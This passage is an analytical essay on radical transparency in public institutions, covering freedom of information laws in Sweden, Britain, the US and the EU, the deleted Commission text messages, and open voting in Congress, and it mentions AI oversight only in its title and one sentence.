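# Radical transparency in public institutions and in the oversight of AI

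## What radical transparency means and what it promises

Radical transparency is the principle that an institution should make its deliberations and data public by default and treat secrecy as an exception that needs a reason. Most public bodies in democracies publish their decisions and accounts but keep their meetings, drafts and working figures private unless a law or a court requires disclosure. A city council that posts the text of a new parking rule is transparent in the ordinary sense. It comes close to radical transparency if it also posts the traffic counts, the letters from shopkeepers who lobbied against the rule and a recording of the meeting at which members argued about it. The idea began with governments, but reformers have also applied it to banks and logging companies. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a version of it for the companies that train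 the most capable AI models.

The usual argument for openness is that it promotes accountability, a relation in which someone must answer for their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Openness is at most a means to accountability, though people often speak as if the two were the same. How well it serves that purpose depends on details that the word "transparency" tends to obscure.

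### Four questions

Transparency became a fashionable word in the 1990s, and *End of Secrecy* (Foreign Policy, 1998) defines it simply as "the opposite of secrecy". That definition leaves almost everything unspecified. In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, Bruno (2017) objects to treating transparency as a substance that an institution has more or less of, and asks instead what officials make visible, to whom, when and how. In practice, who decides on the exceptions matters at least as much. Radical transparency can therefore be distinguished from ordinary disclosure by what the institution shows, who gets to see it, how soon, and who decides what stays hidden.

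An institution can disclose its decisions, its reasons, its discussions or its raw data. Heald's main distinction in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (2022) is between events, such as a health service's results or a ministry's spending, and processes. Heald divides processes into the rules an institution follows and the way its members apply them in practice. British universities, for example, publish detailed marking regulations, but not the mark each examiner gave a script or how the examination board settled a disagreement. Heald suspects that if examiners expected these details to be published, they would set papers they could mark more mechanically.

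Radical proposals call for process transparency, which means publishing how officials reached a decision, including who said what. For instance, as Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang published transcripts of meetings. Rationale transparency is more modest. It means publishing the reasons and evidence for a decision, but not the discussion behind it. Judges practise it when they confer in private and then issue a judgment that explains their reasons.

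A dispute that Bruno recounts shows why the difference matters. In September 2016 the FBI published investigative files on Hillary Clinton's handling of classified information, "in the interest of transparency". Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked why the bureau had not done the same for its inquiries into the 2008 financial crisis, including those into nine people whom a watchdog agency had referred to it. Bruno thinks Warren had a real grievance but misdescribed it. The FBI ordinarily has good reason to keep evidence about uncharged suspects confidential, but it owed the public an explanation of its final decision not to pursue the cases.

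Radical transparency means disclosing information to everyone, at least by default. Other forms of transparency may limit the audience to a regulator, an auditor or a parliamentary committee. Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different amounts of information. For example, European Union members share some of their fiscal data with European institutions in confidence.

Heald contrasts retrospective transparency, where an institution works for a period and then answers for the results, with real-time transparency, where it answers for its work continuously. Real-time transparency takes more effort away from the work and gives officials more reason to make the figures look better than they are. Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports from listed companies after a government-commissioned review concluded that they encouraged short-term thinking. Suddenly changing the rules can also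 do damage. Officials who wrote candidly on the understanding that their papers would stay closed for thirty years have a fair complaint if the government opens them early.

Every serious scheme allows exceptions to its default of openness, since privacy, security and trade secrets all have some claim to protection. But an institution that alone decides what those exceptions cover can satisfy every other part of the definition and still hide what it likes. The extreme case is what US lawyers call a Glomar response, in which an agency refuses even to confirm that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) includes an argument that this practice can be legitimate if the public has debated the list of permitted grounds and someone checks how officials use it.

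### From publicity to WikiLeaks

According to Bruno, the word "transparency" entered mainstream political use in the 1990s; earlier writers said "publicity". Sweden adopted the first freedom of information law in 1766, but the fullest early theory of publicity came from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), who held that under it "no evil can continue".

Bentham's constitutional writings give a central place to what he called the Public Opinion Tribunal. According to Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy*, it consisted of anyone in the world, citizen or foreigner, man or woman, who took an interest in what officials did. Its members listened to debates, gathered information, wrote and protested, and those who had the vote could remove officials from their posts. Publicity was the tribunal's only immediate weapon. Bentham therefore wanted officials to have a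 legal duty to produce the information it needed, and he wanted to stop governments from banning or taxing political discussion. He made an exception for national security but insisted on independent scrutiny in case the exception became a cover for oppression. He was less cautious elsewhere, calling secrecy in the foreign department "altogether useless" (quoted in Fluck, 2015, *The Promise of Global Transparency*).

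The best-known sentence in the literature, "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," was written about bankers' fees rather than government. It comes from *What Publicity Can Do* (Brandeis 1913), which the American lawyer Louis Brandeis published in *Harper's Weekly* that December. He reported that J. P. Morgan & Co. had taken 3 per cent of a $170 million railway bond issue, or $5.1 million, essentially for getting other firms to underwrite and sell the bonds. Investors ultimately bore such costs, and Brandeis thought they accepted them largely out of ignorance and would refuse to buy if they were told. He pointed to London, where that spring the public had taken only about a tenth of nine new issues worth some $136 million. The *Daily Mail* attributed this to resentment of underwriters' commissions. One newspaper's reading of one bad season is thin evidence, but Brandeis's reasoning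 is clear. He thought the law need not cap fees because informed buyers would push them down.

People who quote Brandeis's line about sunlight tend to forget that he also cared how the information reached investors. He thought that filing a statement with a federal commissioner was not enough, and compared it to a food law under which manufacturers deposited their list of ingredients with a government department and left the label blank. He wanted the banker's commission printed in large type in every circular and advertisement, and he did not want investors to be able to waive the right to see it. Brandeis wrote that an earlier British law had largely failed, partly because companies filed their statements only with an official.

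The phrase "radical transparency" entered political argument in 2001, in a *Foreign Affairs* article on economic development. Hammond (2001) wrote mainly about bringing credit, communications, information and energy to poor communities, but Heemsbergen (2021), in *Radical Transparency and Digital Democracy*, traces the term to a passage on how cheap networks open up data that organisations had kept confidential. Hammond's example was Global Forest Watch, which combined satellite images with reports from the ground, compared what loggers did with what their leases allowed, and posted the results online with the names of the companies and countries. Outsiders disclosed this information without the agreement of the loggers or the governments.

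WikiLeaks, the website that published leaked US State Department cables, took disclosure from outside much further. Heemsbergen treats it as the model case of radical transparency, in which people outside an institution use a new medium to expose its secrets and so change what citizens expect to know. Heemsbergen's book gives a precedent from 1771, when London printers were illegally selling reports of what members said in Parliament. The Lord Mayor, Brass Crosby, refused to give a printer up and spent six weeks in the Tower of London for it. The reports continued and grew into Hansard, the official record of debates, named after one of the pamphleteers.

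The Hansard story is good evidence that leaking can become official practice, but the two handle exceptions differently. A parliament that publishes its debates can also state what it will withhold and answer for that choice, whereas with a leak, the leaker decides what to withhold. Fenster (2012), in *The Transparency Fix*, calls WikiLeaks a "vigilante" remedy because its founders saw themselves as enforcing a public right by means outside the law. Heald is harsher, arguing that unprincipled release often disrupts government, while orderly release rarely does.

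### Five claims and what they depend on

Advocates of openness tend to claim that it deters misconduct, improves decisions, informs voters, spreads power beyond insiders, and earns trust. These are separate causal claims, and a single reform could support one and refute another, so it makes sense to assess them one at a time. Baume and Papadopoulos (2018), in *Transparency*, compare Bentham's "inventory of virtuous effects" with a more sceptical modern literature.

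Deterrence is the oldest of these promises. The obvious test is whether officials steal less once they know that others will look. This is hard to measure because, as Heald warns, corruption may take more sophisticated forms under scrutiny. A fall in detected cases would then be weak evidence that officials were stealing less.

Transparency could improve decisions by making officials prepare more carefully, because they are being watched, or by letting outsiders send in knowledge that the officials lack. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses the outsiders' knowledge. But people who are being watched may also stop voicing doubts. Researchers call the good influence of being watched a discipline effect and the bad one a conformity effect, and economists have used the published transcripts of the US central bank to look for both.

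Surveys and election results can show whether openness informs voters, since they measure what people know and how they vote. Testing the claim about power requires evidence of who actually uses the material, and there is already some reason to doubt that claim. Heemsbergen notes that companies use the US Freedom of Information Act far more than civic groups do, and that a market has grown up in reselling the results. The legal scholar David Pozen goes further, arguing that American openness laws have strengthened business interests and well-financed lobbies at the expense of regulation. Heald, who reports the argument at length, doubts that it applies to the European Union, where disclosure is one of the regulators' own tools.

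Of the promised benefits, trust is the hardest to interpret. Fluck observes that distrust of governments has persisted even as they publish more. An advocate can fairly answer that some governments deserve distrust. If disclosure exposes real faults, a drop in trust is a sign that it is working, so a survey of trust means little without an independent measure of how the institution behaves.

Publication alone produces none of these results. Someone has to read and understand the information, and that reader, or somebody the reader can alert, must have the power to act on it. For behaviour to change in advance, people in the institution must also expect such action. Heald similarly distinguishes nominal transparency, which is compliance on paper, from effective transparency, which requires an audience able to get at the information, understand it and use it. The two can differ. Britain scores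 well on international indices of fiscal openness, yet for more than 25 years its Treasury denied that it used public-private partnerships to keep liabilities off the government's balance sheet. In 2018 John Manzoni, the chief executive of the civil service, told a parliamentary committee that this had been the key motive.

The five claims depend on different parts of this chain. Deterrence needs all of it, especially the expectation of consequences, since an official who does not foresee them has no reason to hold back. Informing voters requires release and understanding, since voters already have the power to act through their vote. Outsiders can improve a decision only if they see the papers before officials have settled it and if somebody inside is obliged to listen. Disclosure spreads power only to those who can interpret it, so much depends on the journalists, auditors, researchers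 and rivals who turn raw disclosure into something the public can use. Trust may suffer when people understand what was disclosed but nobody can act on it, because they have then learned of a wrong and seen it go unpunished.

Suppose a town pays a company owned by a councillor's cousin twice the going rate to grit its roads. The council adopts a policy of openness and publishes its contracts, but the councillors agreed on the price over dinner, so the file contains only the signed page and doesn't show how the price was set. Suppose instead that the council publishes everything, in nine hundred scanned pages, but the town's newspaper closed years ago and nobody reads them. Or a retired accountant does read them and works out the overcharge, but the contract has four years to run, the next election is also four years away, and the regional auditor has no authority over road maintenance. Now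 suppose the auditor has that authority, cancels the contract and recovers some of the money. This is a kind of accountability, but the policy didn't deter the councillors, because they had never heard of an auditor doing such a thing when they signed, though it might deter the next council.

### The case against full visibility

Mark Fenster, an American law professor, doubts that the chain can ever work as the grander versions of the ideal require. In the 2012 article he argued that transparency is a contested political cause that "masquerades as an administrative tool". Each campaign for it, whether for information laws, against corruption, for open data or around WikiLeaks, has its own theory of what is wrong with the state. According to a review published by the Federation of American Scientists, his 2017 book, also called *The Transparency Fix*, holds that nobody has ever achieved a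 fully visible state under rational public control and that nobody will. In Fenster's view, better laws and more honest officials would not change this, because documents record only part of how officials decide, selective releases mislead, complete ones overwhelm, and the public is often busy with other things.

The reviewer grants most of this but points to cases where disclosure has helped. Timely disclosure of environmental contamination saves lives, and prosecutors in Latin America have brought more than 100 trials of suspected war criminals with evidence from declassified US documents and information requests. Fenster does not deny such cases, but he claims that disclosure "by itself" will not transform a government. The trials tend to support him, since they also required prosecutors to read the documents and courts with the power to convict.

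The exchange leaves open whether openness should be the default, or whether governments should release only what has an evident use. The political scientist Archon Fung and his colleagues favour such targeted disclosure, meaning relevant facts in an easily understood form, tied to choices that people actually face. This is much less likely to overwhelm readers. But it relies on somebody knowing beforehand what will matter, and the officials who filed those American papers are unlikely to have foreseen their use in a Latin American courtroom. That seems to me the best argument for openness by default, and Fenster's critique does not really address it.

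Bruno objects on different grounds, arguing that democracy needs both secrecy and openness, whereas critics and advocates alike tend to treat secrecy as a regrettable compromise of democratic principle. On his account, representatives may sometimes deliberate in private, but they must explain and answer for every final decision, the standing policies that guide them and their completed performance. This comes close to rationale transparency. Bruno also holds that officials owe these explanations whether or not any good comes of them, so disappointing results on deterrence or trust would not count against the duty.

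The political theorist Simone Chambers makes the practical case for closed discussion, and Heald takes up her examples of juries, peace negotiations and hiring committees. Participants can admit what they want and trade in private, whereas in front of an audience they say what their constituents want to hear, and making concessions starts to look like betrayal. The public then needs a chance to ratify the result. Forcing such talks into the open may also just move them to another private setting, an effect known as displacement. Heald mentions "sofa government", a critics' name for the business that ministers in Britain's 1997–2010 Labour administration did outside formal meetings.

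Defenders of openness deny that it harms deliberation. Gary Bass, Danielle Brian and Norman Eisen, in a 2014 Brookings Institution paper that Bruno discusses, see no reason to think that backroom deals make for better government. They argue that openness helps a society solve problems before they become crises. Heald draws the disagreement as two curves showing how well government works as openness increases. The pessimist thinks that government works fairly well in secrecy, improves a little with some exposure and then declines. The optimist thinks that it works badly in secrecy and keeps improving for much longer. Both curves peak before full exposure, and only a "super-optimist" expects gains all the way. But the curves illustrate assumptions, and we can find where a real institution sits on them only by studying actual cases.

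Relying on published reasons still leaves problems. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen points out that openness often means asking experts to explain themselves to non-experts, who cannot follow much of the real reasoning. Experts who know this have a motive to replace their real reasons with ones that non-experts will like. An intermediary with the right training can help by checking the real reasons on the public's behalf, but the public must then decide whether to trust the intermediary.

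Radical transparency still has to deal with secrets that everyone agrees are necessary. Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that a political act affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, held nearly the reverse. He thought that some acts may be right only if they stay secret, and that it may be best to keep this doctrine secret too. Kant's test still allows some secrecy because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, it applies to the principle behind an act and not to the act itself. A police force cannot announce the date of a raid on the local mafia, but it can publish and defend the rule that allows unannounced raids. An institution can likewise publish its grounds for withholding documents even when it cannot publish the documents. The independent scrutiny that Bentham demanded then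 provides a check on whether officials keep to those grounds.

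## Sweden's open files and later freedom of information laws

Sweden's government files have been open to the public, with interruptions, since 1766, longer than any other country's. Erkkilä (2020), in *Transparency in Public Administration*, links the original law to the spread of printing and to discontent with mercantilist economic policy. The law gave Swedes the right to publish information about the state, including its documents. King Gustav III largely undid it after seizing power in 1772, and it returned after the revolution of 1809. Most other governments kept their files closed until well into the twentieth century.

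Two laws now govern access. According to the Swedish National Data Service's *Public access and secrecy*, the Freedom of the Press Act, which is part of the constitution, establishes the right of access, and the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act of 2009 sets out what authorities must withhold.

### How a Swedish request works

The right covers "official documents", which include images and computer files as well as paper. A document is official if a public authority holds it and either received it from outside or drew it up. A lobbyist's letter becomes official when it arrives, while a document the authority writes becomes official when the authority sends it out, approves the final version or closes the case it belongs to. According to the Government Offices of Sweden's *The principle of public access to official documents*, memoranda and draft decisions do not normally count,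 though a draft can become official if the authority keeps it in the archived file.

This makes Swedish openness more limited than its reputation suggests. The public can read the evidence, the incoming letters and the final reasons, but often not the internal argument, so the system is closer to rationale transparency than to process transparency. A student thesis at Lund University, *Handlingsoffentlighet i det digitala samhället*, concluded from Swedish case law that a document officials keep editing online becomes official only when someone sends it or, for instance, prints it. If that is right, officials could work together in the same file for years without creating anything a citizen can request.

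Under Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, as published by CYRILLA, an online collection of laws, officials may not ask who is requesting a document or why, unless they need to know in order to decide whether secrecy applies. They must produce the document "forthwith, or as soon as possible", according to the act as quoted by RTI Rating, an international index of access laws. They can leave out drafts that nobody sent or archived. For example, if a resident asks her municipality for the papers behind its decision to close a swimming pool, and the file contains an engineer's report, letters from swimmers, the final recommendation and two such drafts of it, the official can leave out the drafts.

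He then checks the rest for secrets, which Stockholm University's *Records and public records* describes as compulsory before any release. The constitution allows secrecy on seven grounds, which include national security, crime prevention, people's private circumstances and the protection of animal and plant species, but not embarrassment to the council. A statute must spell out each restriction. One swimmer's letter describes a child's illness, so he blacks out that passage and sends everything else. An authority can sometimes instead release a document with a reservation, for example that the recipient may use it for research but not publish it. According to the Council of Europe, the recipient can appeal against such a condition but can face a criminal penalty for breaking it.

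If the municipality refuses, the resident can ask for a written decision and challenge it in an administrative court of appeal. This gives her the outside check that Bentham thought any system of exceptions needed. The check is weaker at the highest levels of the state. An appeal against a minister's refusal goes to the government, and nobody can appeal a refusal by the government or parliament itself.

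Local authorities often fail to follow these rules. *They Talk the Talk* tested compliance by sending requests to 462 randomly chosen local administrations and municipally owned companies. It studied Sweden because compliance there was expected to be among the highest of any country. Fewer than half of the organisations did what the law required, and the companies did no worse than the administrations. Random selection and real requests make this strong evidence about local government, though it does not cover the ministries, where the stakes are higher.

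### Empty archives

Critics of access laws argue that officials will write less down if they expect strangers to read their files, which is a more serious problem than slow or grudging replies. Expanding the right to see documents would then leave less in the record to see. Historians and archivists call the result "empty archives". It would be a form of displacement, since officials would continue their discussions by telephone or in the corridor.

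The Swedish evidence that openness changes what people put on record is mostly testimony. Archivists there have described officials who occasionally fail to put matters in writing, and members of the public who tone down their letters because others may read them. They thought officials far more often wrote a document but failed to register it, which makes it hard to find. None of them thought these habits were frequent enough to be a major problem. Archivists are well placed to notice an unregistered letter, but they cannot count conversations that nobody recorded.

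Journalists give a similar picture. The Euromedia Research Group's *Practice of access to information*, which draws on interviews with reporters, mentions some cases of officials who avoided writing down decisions to escape scrutiny, but concludes that access to most kinds of document is still very good. It also reports that secrecy clauses have become steadily more common over the past fifty years. The few reported cases show that some officials avoid written records, but they are little evidence of how common this is. Researchers also cannot compare modern Swedish files with those from before the law, because the law is older than the modern civil service.

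Britain should offer a better test of whether access laws discourage officials from writing things down, since its Freedom of Information Act came into force only in January 2005. The act gives anyone a right to recorded information, including drafts, and authorities normally have twenty working days to answer. Officials can withhold material about policymaking, but for most of it they must first weigh the public interest in releasing it. A requester can complain to an independent Information Commissioner and then go to a tribunal. A British official who writes a frank note therefore cannot be sure whether a regulator will order its release years later, while a Swedish official has a fair idea of which papers will stay private. Any discouraging effect should be stronger in Britain for this reason.

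Tony Blair, whose government passed the UK's Freedom of Information Act, later called it a mistake and argued that ministers need to discuss policy candidly in private. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London interviewed officials across central government for a book published in 2010, and found little evidence that the act had made them keep worse records. In 2012 the House of Commons Justice Committee heard former ministers and senior civil servants say that it had, but could not conclude with any certainty that the act had had a chilling effect.

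Both inquiries relied on what insiders said about themselves and their colleagues. Officials have reason to deny avoiding records, because doing so is bad practice, and former ministers who dislike the act have reason to exaggerate the problem. Even a real decline in record-keeping would be hard to attribute to the law, because email was replacing the formal memorandum in the same years and the "sofa government" that critics complained of had begun well before 2005. Officials also have a reason to keep notes, since without them they have no defence when a public inquiry asks who approved what. The most direct method would be to compare the files of similar decisions before and after 2005, but the first files created under the act have only recently begun to reach the National Archives. For now, the British research gives good reason to doubt a large general effect. It can't rule out a small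 one, or one confined to the most sensitive decisions, which historians would most want to read about.

### The American law and Pozen's objection

The United States' Freedom of Information Act took effect in 1967, earlier than Britain's. Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, about 14 per cent more than the year before and well over twice as many as in 2015. The US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) gives a backlog of 339,671 requests at the end of that year, up 27 per cent. A request counts as backlogged when it has waited longer than the legal limit, usually twenty working days. Even requests agencies classed as simple took an average of 49 days.

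Meanwhile, the staff handling requests fell from the equivalent of 5,628 full-time employees to 4,823 in a year. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from OGIS, the federal office that oversees the act's operation, notes that many experienced specialists had left government. Agencies still closed a record number of requests, so rising demand explains part of the backlog.

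Few requesters get everything they ask for. Agencies released the records in full for about 10 per cent of the requests they closed and in part for 38 per cent. They found no records for another 30 per cent, and refused only 3 per cent outright under the act's exemptions. Most of the rest ended for procedural reasons, such as a defective or duplicate request. Privacy accounted for about 61 per cent of the exemptions that agencies cited, and the exemption that protects internal deliberation, among other privileged material, accounted for 6 per cent. That share is lower than the argument over candour might suggest, but it is a poor guide to how agencies treat policy papers because so many requests are for personal files.

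The Justice Department's summary does not break requests down by who made them, so it does not show what share came from businesses. The best counts cover single agencies. Margaret Kwoka, an American law professor, examined several agencies' request logs for *FOIA, Inc.* (2016). Commercial requesters made roughly two-thirds of the requests at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and about three-quarters at the Food and Drug Administration. Many were companies looking into competitors, or firms that resell the records they obtain.

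Such figures support part of Pozen's argument in *Transparency's Ideological Drift*. Pozen writes that American reformers built most of the country's disclosure law in two periods, around 1900 and between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. In both, they hoped that publicity would produce a stronger and fairer regulatory state. Brandeis, for example, wanted it to help control big business. Since then, Pozen argues, people have increasingly used transparency to shrink government and to prevent other kinds of regulation. He calls this "ideological drift", the legal scholar Jack Balkin's term for an idea that keeps its wording while its political effect moves towards the opposite side. Pozen compares it to the phrase "colour-blind constitution", which was a radical demand for racial equality in 1896 but was used by conservatives against affirmative action a century later.

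Pozen blames several developments, including corporate use of the access laws, the growth of national security secrecy and the rise of free-market ideas about regulation. But he thinks the most basic cause may be diminishing returns. The first openness laws exposed real abuses and did only modest harm to agencies. Once agencies were subject to many openness rules, each further demand revealed less and did more to hamper their work and damage their reputation. He would keep transparency as one administrative tool among others, to be used where it serves a specific social good.

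The request figures only partly fit this account. The Department of Homeland Security received 60 per cent of all federal requests in 2025, mostly from immigrants and their lawyers seeking the immigrants' own files. The law's main users by number are therefore individuals dealing with the state, and companies dominate only at certain regulators. Pozen could reply that the number of requests is a poor guide to influence, because one manufacturer that obtains its regulator's working papers might change how the agency regulates, which a thousand immigrants obtaining their own files would not do.

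Other countries pose a harder problem for Pozen's argument. Erkkilä attributes the consensual style of Nordic government largely to broad access to information, which lets outside groups take part in making policy. In the Anglo-American tradition, people treat access mainly as a citizen's weapon for controlling the state. Sweden has had open files for most of the past two centuries and built one of the world's largest welfare states during that time, so openness does not inevitably weaken government. Heald also doubts that Pozen's argument applies to the European Union. Pozen writes mainly about the United States, and warns that he is describing a general trend and leaving out many complications. He makes a good case that openness can come to serve the opponents of regulation, but he does not isolate how much of American deregulation the disclosure laws caused.

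### The Commission president's messages

All these laws depend on officials keeping records, but officials use phone messages for business and rarely file them. In May 2021 the journalist Alexander Fanta asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for the texts that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had exchanged with the head of Pfizer about buying COVID-19 vaccines. Her private office looked only for documents that met the Commission's own record-keeping criteria, and found none. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, ruled that this was not a proper search, as the Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2181/2025/MIG* recounts.

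Matina Stevi of *The New York Times* made a similar request and got the same answer, so she and the newspaper sued the Commission. EU courts presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says a document does not exist. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-36/23* (2025), Stevi had produced enough evidence to overturn that presumption, and the Commission had responded with assumptions and shifting accounts. The Commission had not explained where it looked or made clear whether anyone had deleted the texts. The General Court annulled the refusal in May 2025. Legal commentators had hoped for guidance on how institutions should archive messages, but Verfassungsblog's *Text Messages, Transparency, and the Rule of Law* (2025) judged that the ruling largely failed to provide it.

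After the victory, the Commission searched again and told the newspaper that July that the texts no longer existed. Björn Seibert, von der Leyen's head of cabinet, had read them in the summer of 2021 and decided that they were not worth keeping. As heise online's *Pfizergate* points out, Fanta had already asked for them by then. Von der Leyen had since changed phones several times, and her staff said that the old ones had been "formatted and recycled", as quoted in PBS's *EU chief's texts to a pharma boss during pandemic were likely erased*.

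In a second case, a requested message disappeared without anyone deciding to delete it. In late January 2024 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, used the messaging app Signal to write to von der Leyen about the EU's trade talks with the South American bloc Mercosur. Her phone was set to erase messages automatically after a certain time. A journalist asked for the message within days. The Commission's central secretariat registered the request on 31 January and passed it to her office on 2 February. Her office did not act on it for fifteen months, and the secretariat sent no reminder. The Commission replied in July 2025, only after the journalist filed a follow-up application, that the message had disappeared.

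The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in June 2026. Her staff inspected the file and questioned officials, but could not establish whether the phone had erased the message before or after the request arrived. The Commission would not tell them how long the timer ran, citing security. It also argued that Macron had only restated a known French position, so it had no duty to register the message. Anjinho answered in her *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request* that without a record, neither she nor a court could easily check that claim. The journalist noted that the Commission's rules already confine such apps to unimportant matters, so it is hard to see what damaging leak the automatic deletion would prevent.

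This doesn't prove that von der Leyen or her staff chose text messages to escape the access law. They may have wanted convenience or feared hackers, and the messages may have been as trivial as the Commission says. The effect on the public is the same either way, because a head of state and a company chief could message the president directly and the messages never entered the archive. Under Swedish rules, Macron's message would ordinarily have become an official document on arrival, whatever officials thought of its importance.

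Anjinho asked the Commission to preserve any document as soon as somebody requests it, and to keep messages from national leaders and ministers for a reasonable period. Britain's act goes further on the first point by making it a crime to destroy a record to stop a requester from getting it. The Commission replied in August 2026. It is keeping automatic deletion for IT security reasons, according to heise online's *EU-Kommission bleibt trotz Rüge bei automatischer Löschung von Chat-Nachrichten* (2026).

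## Open legislatures in the United States and Vietnam

Before 1971 the US House of Representatives kept no record of how individual members voted on most amendments. Members considered amendments in the Committee of the Whole, which is the full House meeting under looser rules, and on a contested question they walked past tellers who counted them. The chair announced the totals but no names. If an amendment failed in the committee, its supporters had almost no way to force a recorded vote on it later. The Congressional Research Service traces the committee to seventeenth-century England, where the Commons wanted to discuss taxes without the Speaker informing the king.

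Opponents of the Vietnam War tried to find out how members voted by sitting in the visitors' gallery and noting who joined which line, though they sometimes got it wrong. In 1969 and 1970 the House voted this way, without recording members' names, on amendments about the invasion of Cambodia, anti-ballistic missiles and a supersonic airliner. In July 1970 the Democrat Tip O'Neill and the Republican Charles Gubser proposed that clerks should record names whenever a fifth of a quorum asked for it. O'Neill argued that members should be willing to face their constituents on their "true record". Other supporters expected attendance to improve because constituents would notice missed votes. The Rules Committee had split 6–6 on the proposal, but nobody spoke against it on the floor, and the House adopted it by voice vote, which did not record how each member voted.

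The change became part of the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970, which also opened committee hearings and allowed broadcasters to cover them. Electronic voting began in January 1973 and made recorded votes much quicker. House committees opened most of their drafting sessions that year, and Senate committees followed in 1975. The cable channel C-SPAN began televising the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986.

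In March 1971 the House voted on the record to stop paying for the supersonic airliner, which it had supported in an unrecorded vote the year before. This was an early sign that recording members' names could change results, although there had been an election between the two votes and the campaign against the aircraft had grown.

### The open-meeting rule for federal agencies

In 1976 Congress extended the principle to the executive branch with the Government in the Sunshine Act. The law covers agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, that are run by a group of members rather than a single head. There are about 50 of these agencies, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Government in the Sunshine Act*. When members discuss agency business in a group large enough to make decisions for the agency, they must normally announce the meeting a week ahead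 and let the public watch.

Members can obey this rule and still decide most things in private. On a five-member commission, three members make a quorum, so any two can talk privately, and each can then talk to another colleague. Staff can carry messages between offices. Members can also vote on circulated papers without meeting, a procedure called notational voting. The Administrative Conference, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reported in 2014 that 14 of 32 agencies surveyed settled more than three-quarters of their business that way. This doesn't show how much the act changed the way agencies work, because some of that business was surely routine and agencies might have handled it on paper without the act.

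The Conference's earlier review, *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984), is better evidence of displacement. It found that some agencies had shifted from group discussion to one-on-one conversations, memoranda and messages through staff. Agency members had become reluctant to raise important matters in open meetings. The review concluded that this weakened the members as a group and strengthened the chairman and the staff. Members of the public complained that agencies closed meetings on technical grounds and that the discussion in open meetings was sometimes too thin to follow.

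In 1995 a committee of the Conference proposed a trial of five to seven years in which members of some agencies could meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five days and stopped using notational voting for important matters. The public would have lost the right to watch these meetings but learned more about discussions it could not watch anyway. The Conference closed for some years before its full assembly could consider the plan, and in 2014 it was still recommending that Congress consider a trial.

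### Why negotiators want closed doors

Critics of open legislatures make the broader claim that an audience makes compromise harder even when everyone follows the rules. In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage used game theory to model this. In his model, representatives bargain on behalf of constituents who cannot be sure that their representative shares their interests. If constituents watch the talks, a representative can prove loyalty by taking a hard line, even when that makes a worse outcome more likely. If they see only the result, the representative gains nothing by posturing, but a disloyal one can more easily betray them.

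Suppose a union official can settle for a guaranteed 3 per cent pay rise or demand 5 per cent, with an even chance of getting it and an even chance of getting nothing. The demand is worth 2.5 per cent on average, so the members are better off if the official settles. But members watching the talks cannot tell whether an official who settles has judged the employer correctly or stopped fighting hard for them, so an official facing an election may demand 5 per cent anyway. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the economists John Fingleton and Michael Raith find a similar problem when constituents doubt a negotiator's skill rather than loyalty. When the talks are public, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look skilled.

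Sarah Binder and Frances Lee applied this kind of reasoning to Congress in a 2013 report for the American Political Science Association. They focused on deals in which each side concedes what it cares about less. In the Senate's immigration talks that year, Democrats most wanted a path to citizenship for people living in the country illegally, and Republicans most wanted a secure border. Either concession would have looked like surrender if leaked alone, so the senators negotiated the package in private. They then took it through an open committee and an open floor debate, and the Senate passed it.

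Lee argued against openness in testimony to a House committee, *Congressional Transparency* (2019). She first objected that lobbyists use it more than citizens do. Lobbyists can follow a committee in real time, see which member is wavering and organise calls from that member's district before the vote. A staffer who worked on a 2015 law about Medicare payments told Lee and her co-author James Curry that about 15,000 lobbyists wanted to be involved. The negotiators thought secrecy had kept lobbyists from filling the bill with their own provisions.

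Lee also complains that members began to use recorded votes against one another. Roll calls rose steeply after the reforms, and members proposed amendments they didn't expect to pass, to force opponents to cast embarrassing votes before the next election. Real bargaining moved to the offices of party leaders, who decide whom to invite. If she is right, reforms meant to make ordinary members answerable to voters also reduced those members' influence over legislation.

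Her evidence comes mostly from interviews and from deals that succeeded. Henry Waxman, a Democrat, credited secrecy for the pesticide law he negotiated with the Republican Thomas Bliley in 1996, which both chambers passed unanimously. But nobody has counted the secret talks that failed, and negotiators have their own reasons to prefer secrecy.

A leak that prevents a deal may also make representatives more accountable. Leaks undermined attempts to agree on a large deficit-reduction package in 2011 and 2012, when Democratic activists objected to smaller inflation adjustments in federal benefits and Republican activists objected to higher tax rates. Binder and Lee count this as a drawback of transparency. Someone who relied on those benefits might say that openness had worked as O'Neill hoped, by letting people object before their representatives committed themselves. Which view is right depends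 partly on whether the activists spoke for the wider public, and the collapse of the talks doesn't show whether they did.

Gary Bass, Danielle Brian and Norman Eisen, the defenders of openness whose paper Bruno discusses, replied that politicians can make backroom deals as easily as ever and that secrecy keeps power in few hands. They also thought Binder and Lee were blaming transparency for gridlock. Binder denied this in *The Limits of Legislative Transparency*. She and Lee claim only that openness has drawbacks when legislators try to make deals, and that negotiating in private doesn't help if one party prefers no deal. On immigration, for example, a bipartisan group in the House also tried to write a bill but broke up before making progress.

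### Other causes, and evidence from the states

Congress became more partisan after the 1970s. *Causes and Consequences of Polarization* (Barber and McCarty, 2018) describes how the bipartisan coalitions of the 1950s and 1960s gave way to party-line voting. Much else changed in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the cameras and the roll calls contributed. Republicans gradually replaced conservative Southern Democrats. From 1994 either party could hope to win the House at the next election, which gave each more reason to embarrass the other. Lobbying groups also began using email and social media.

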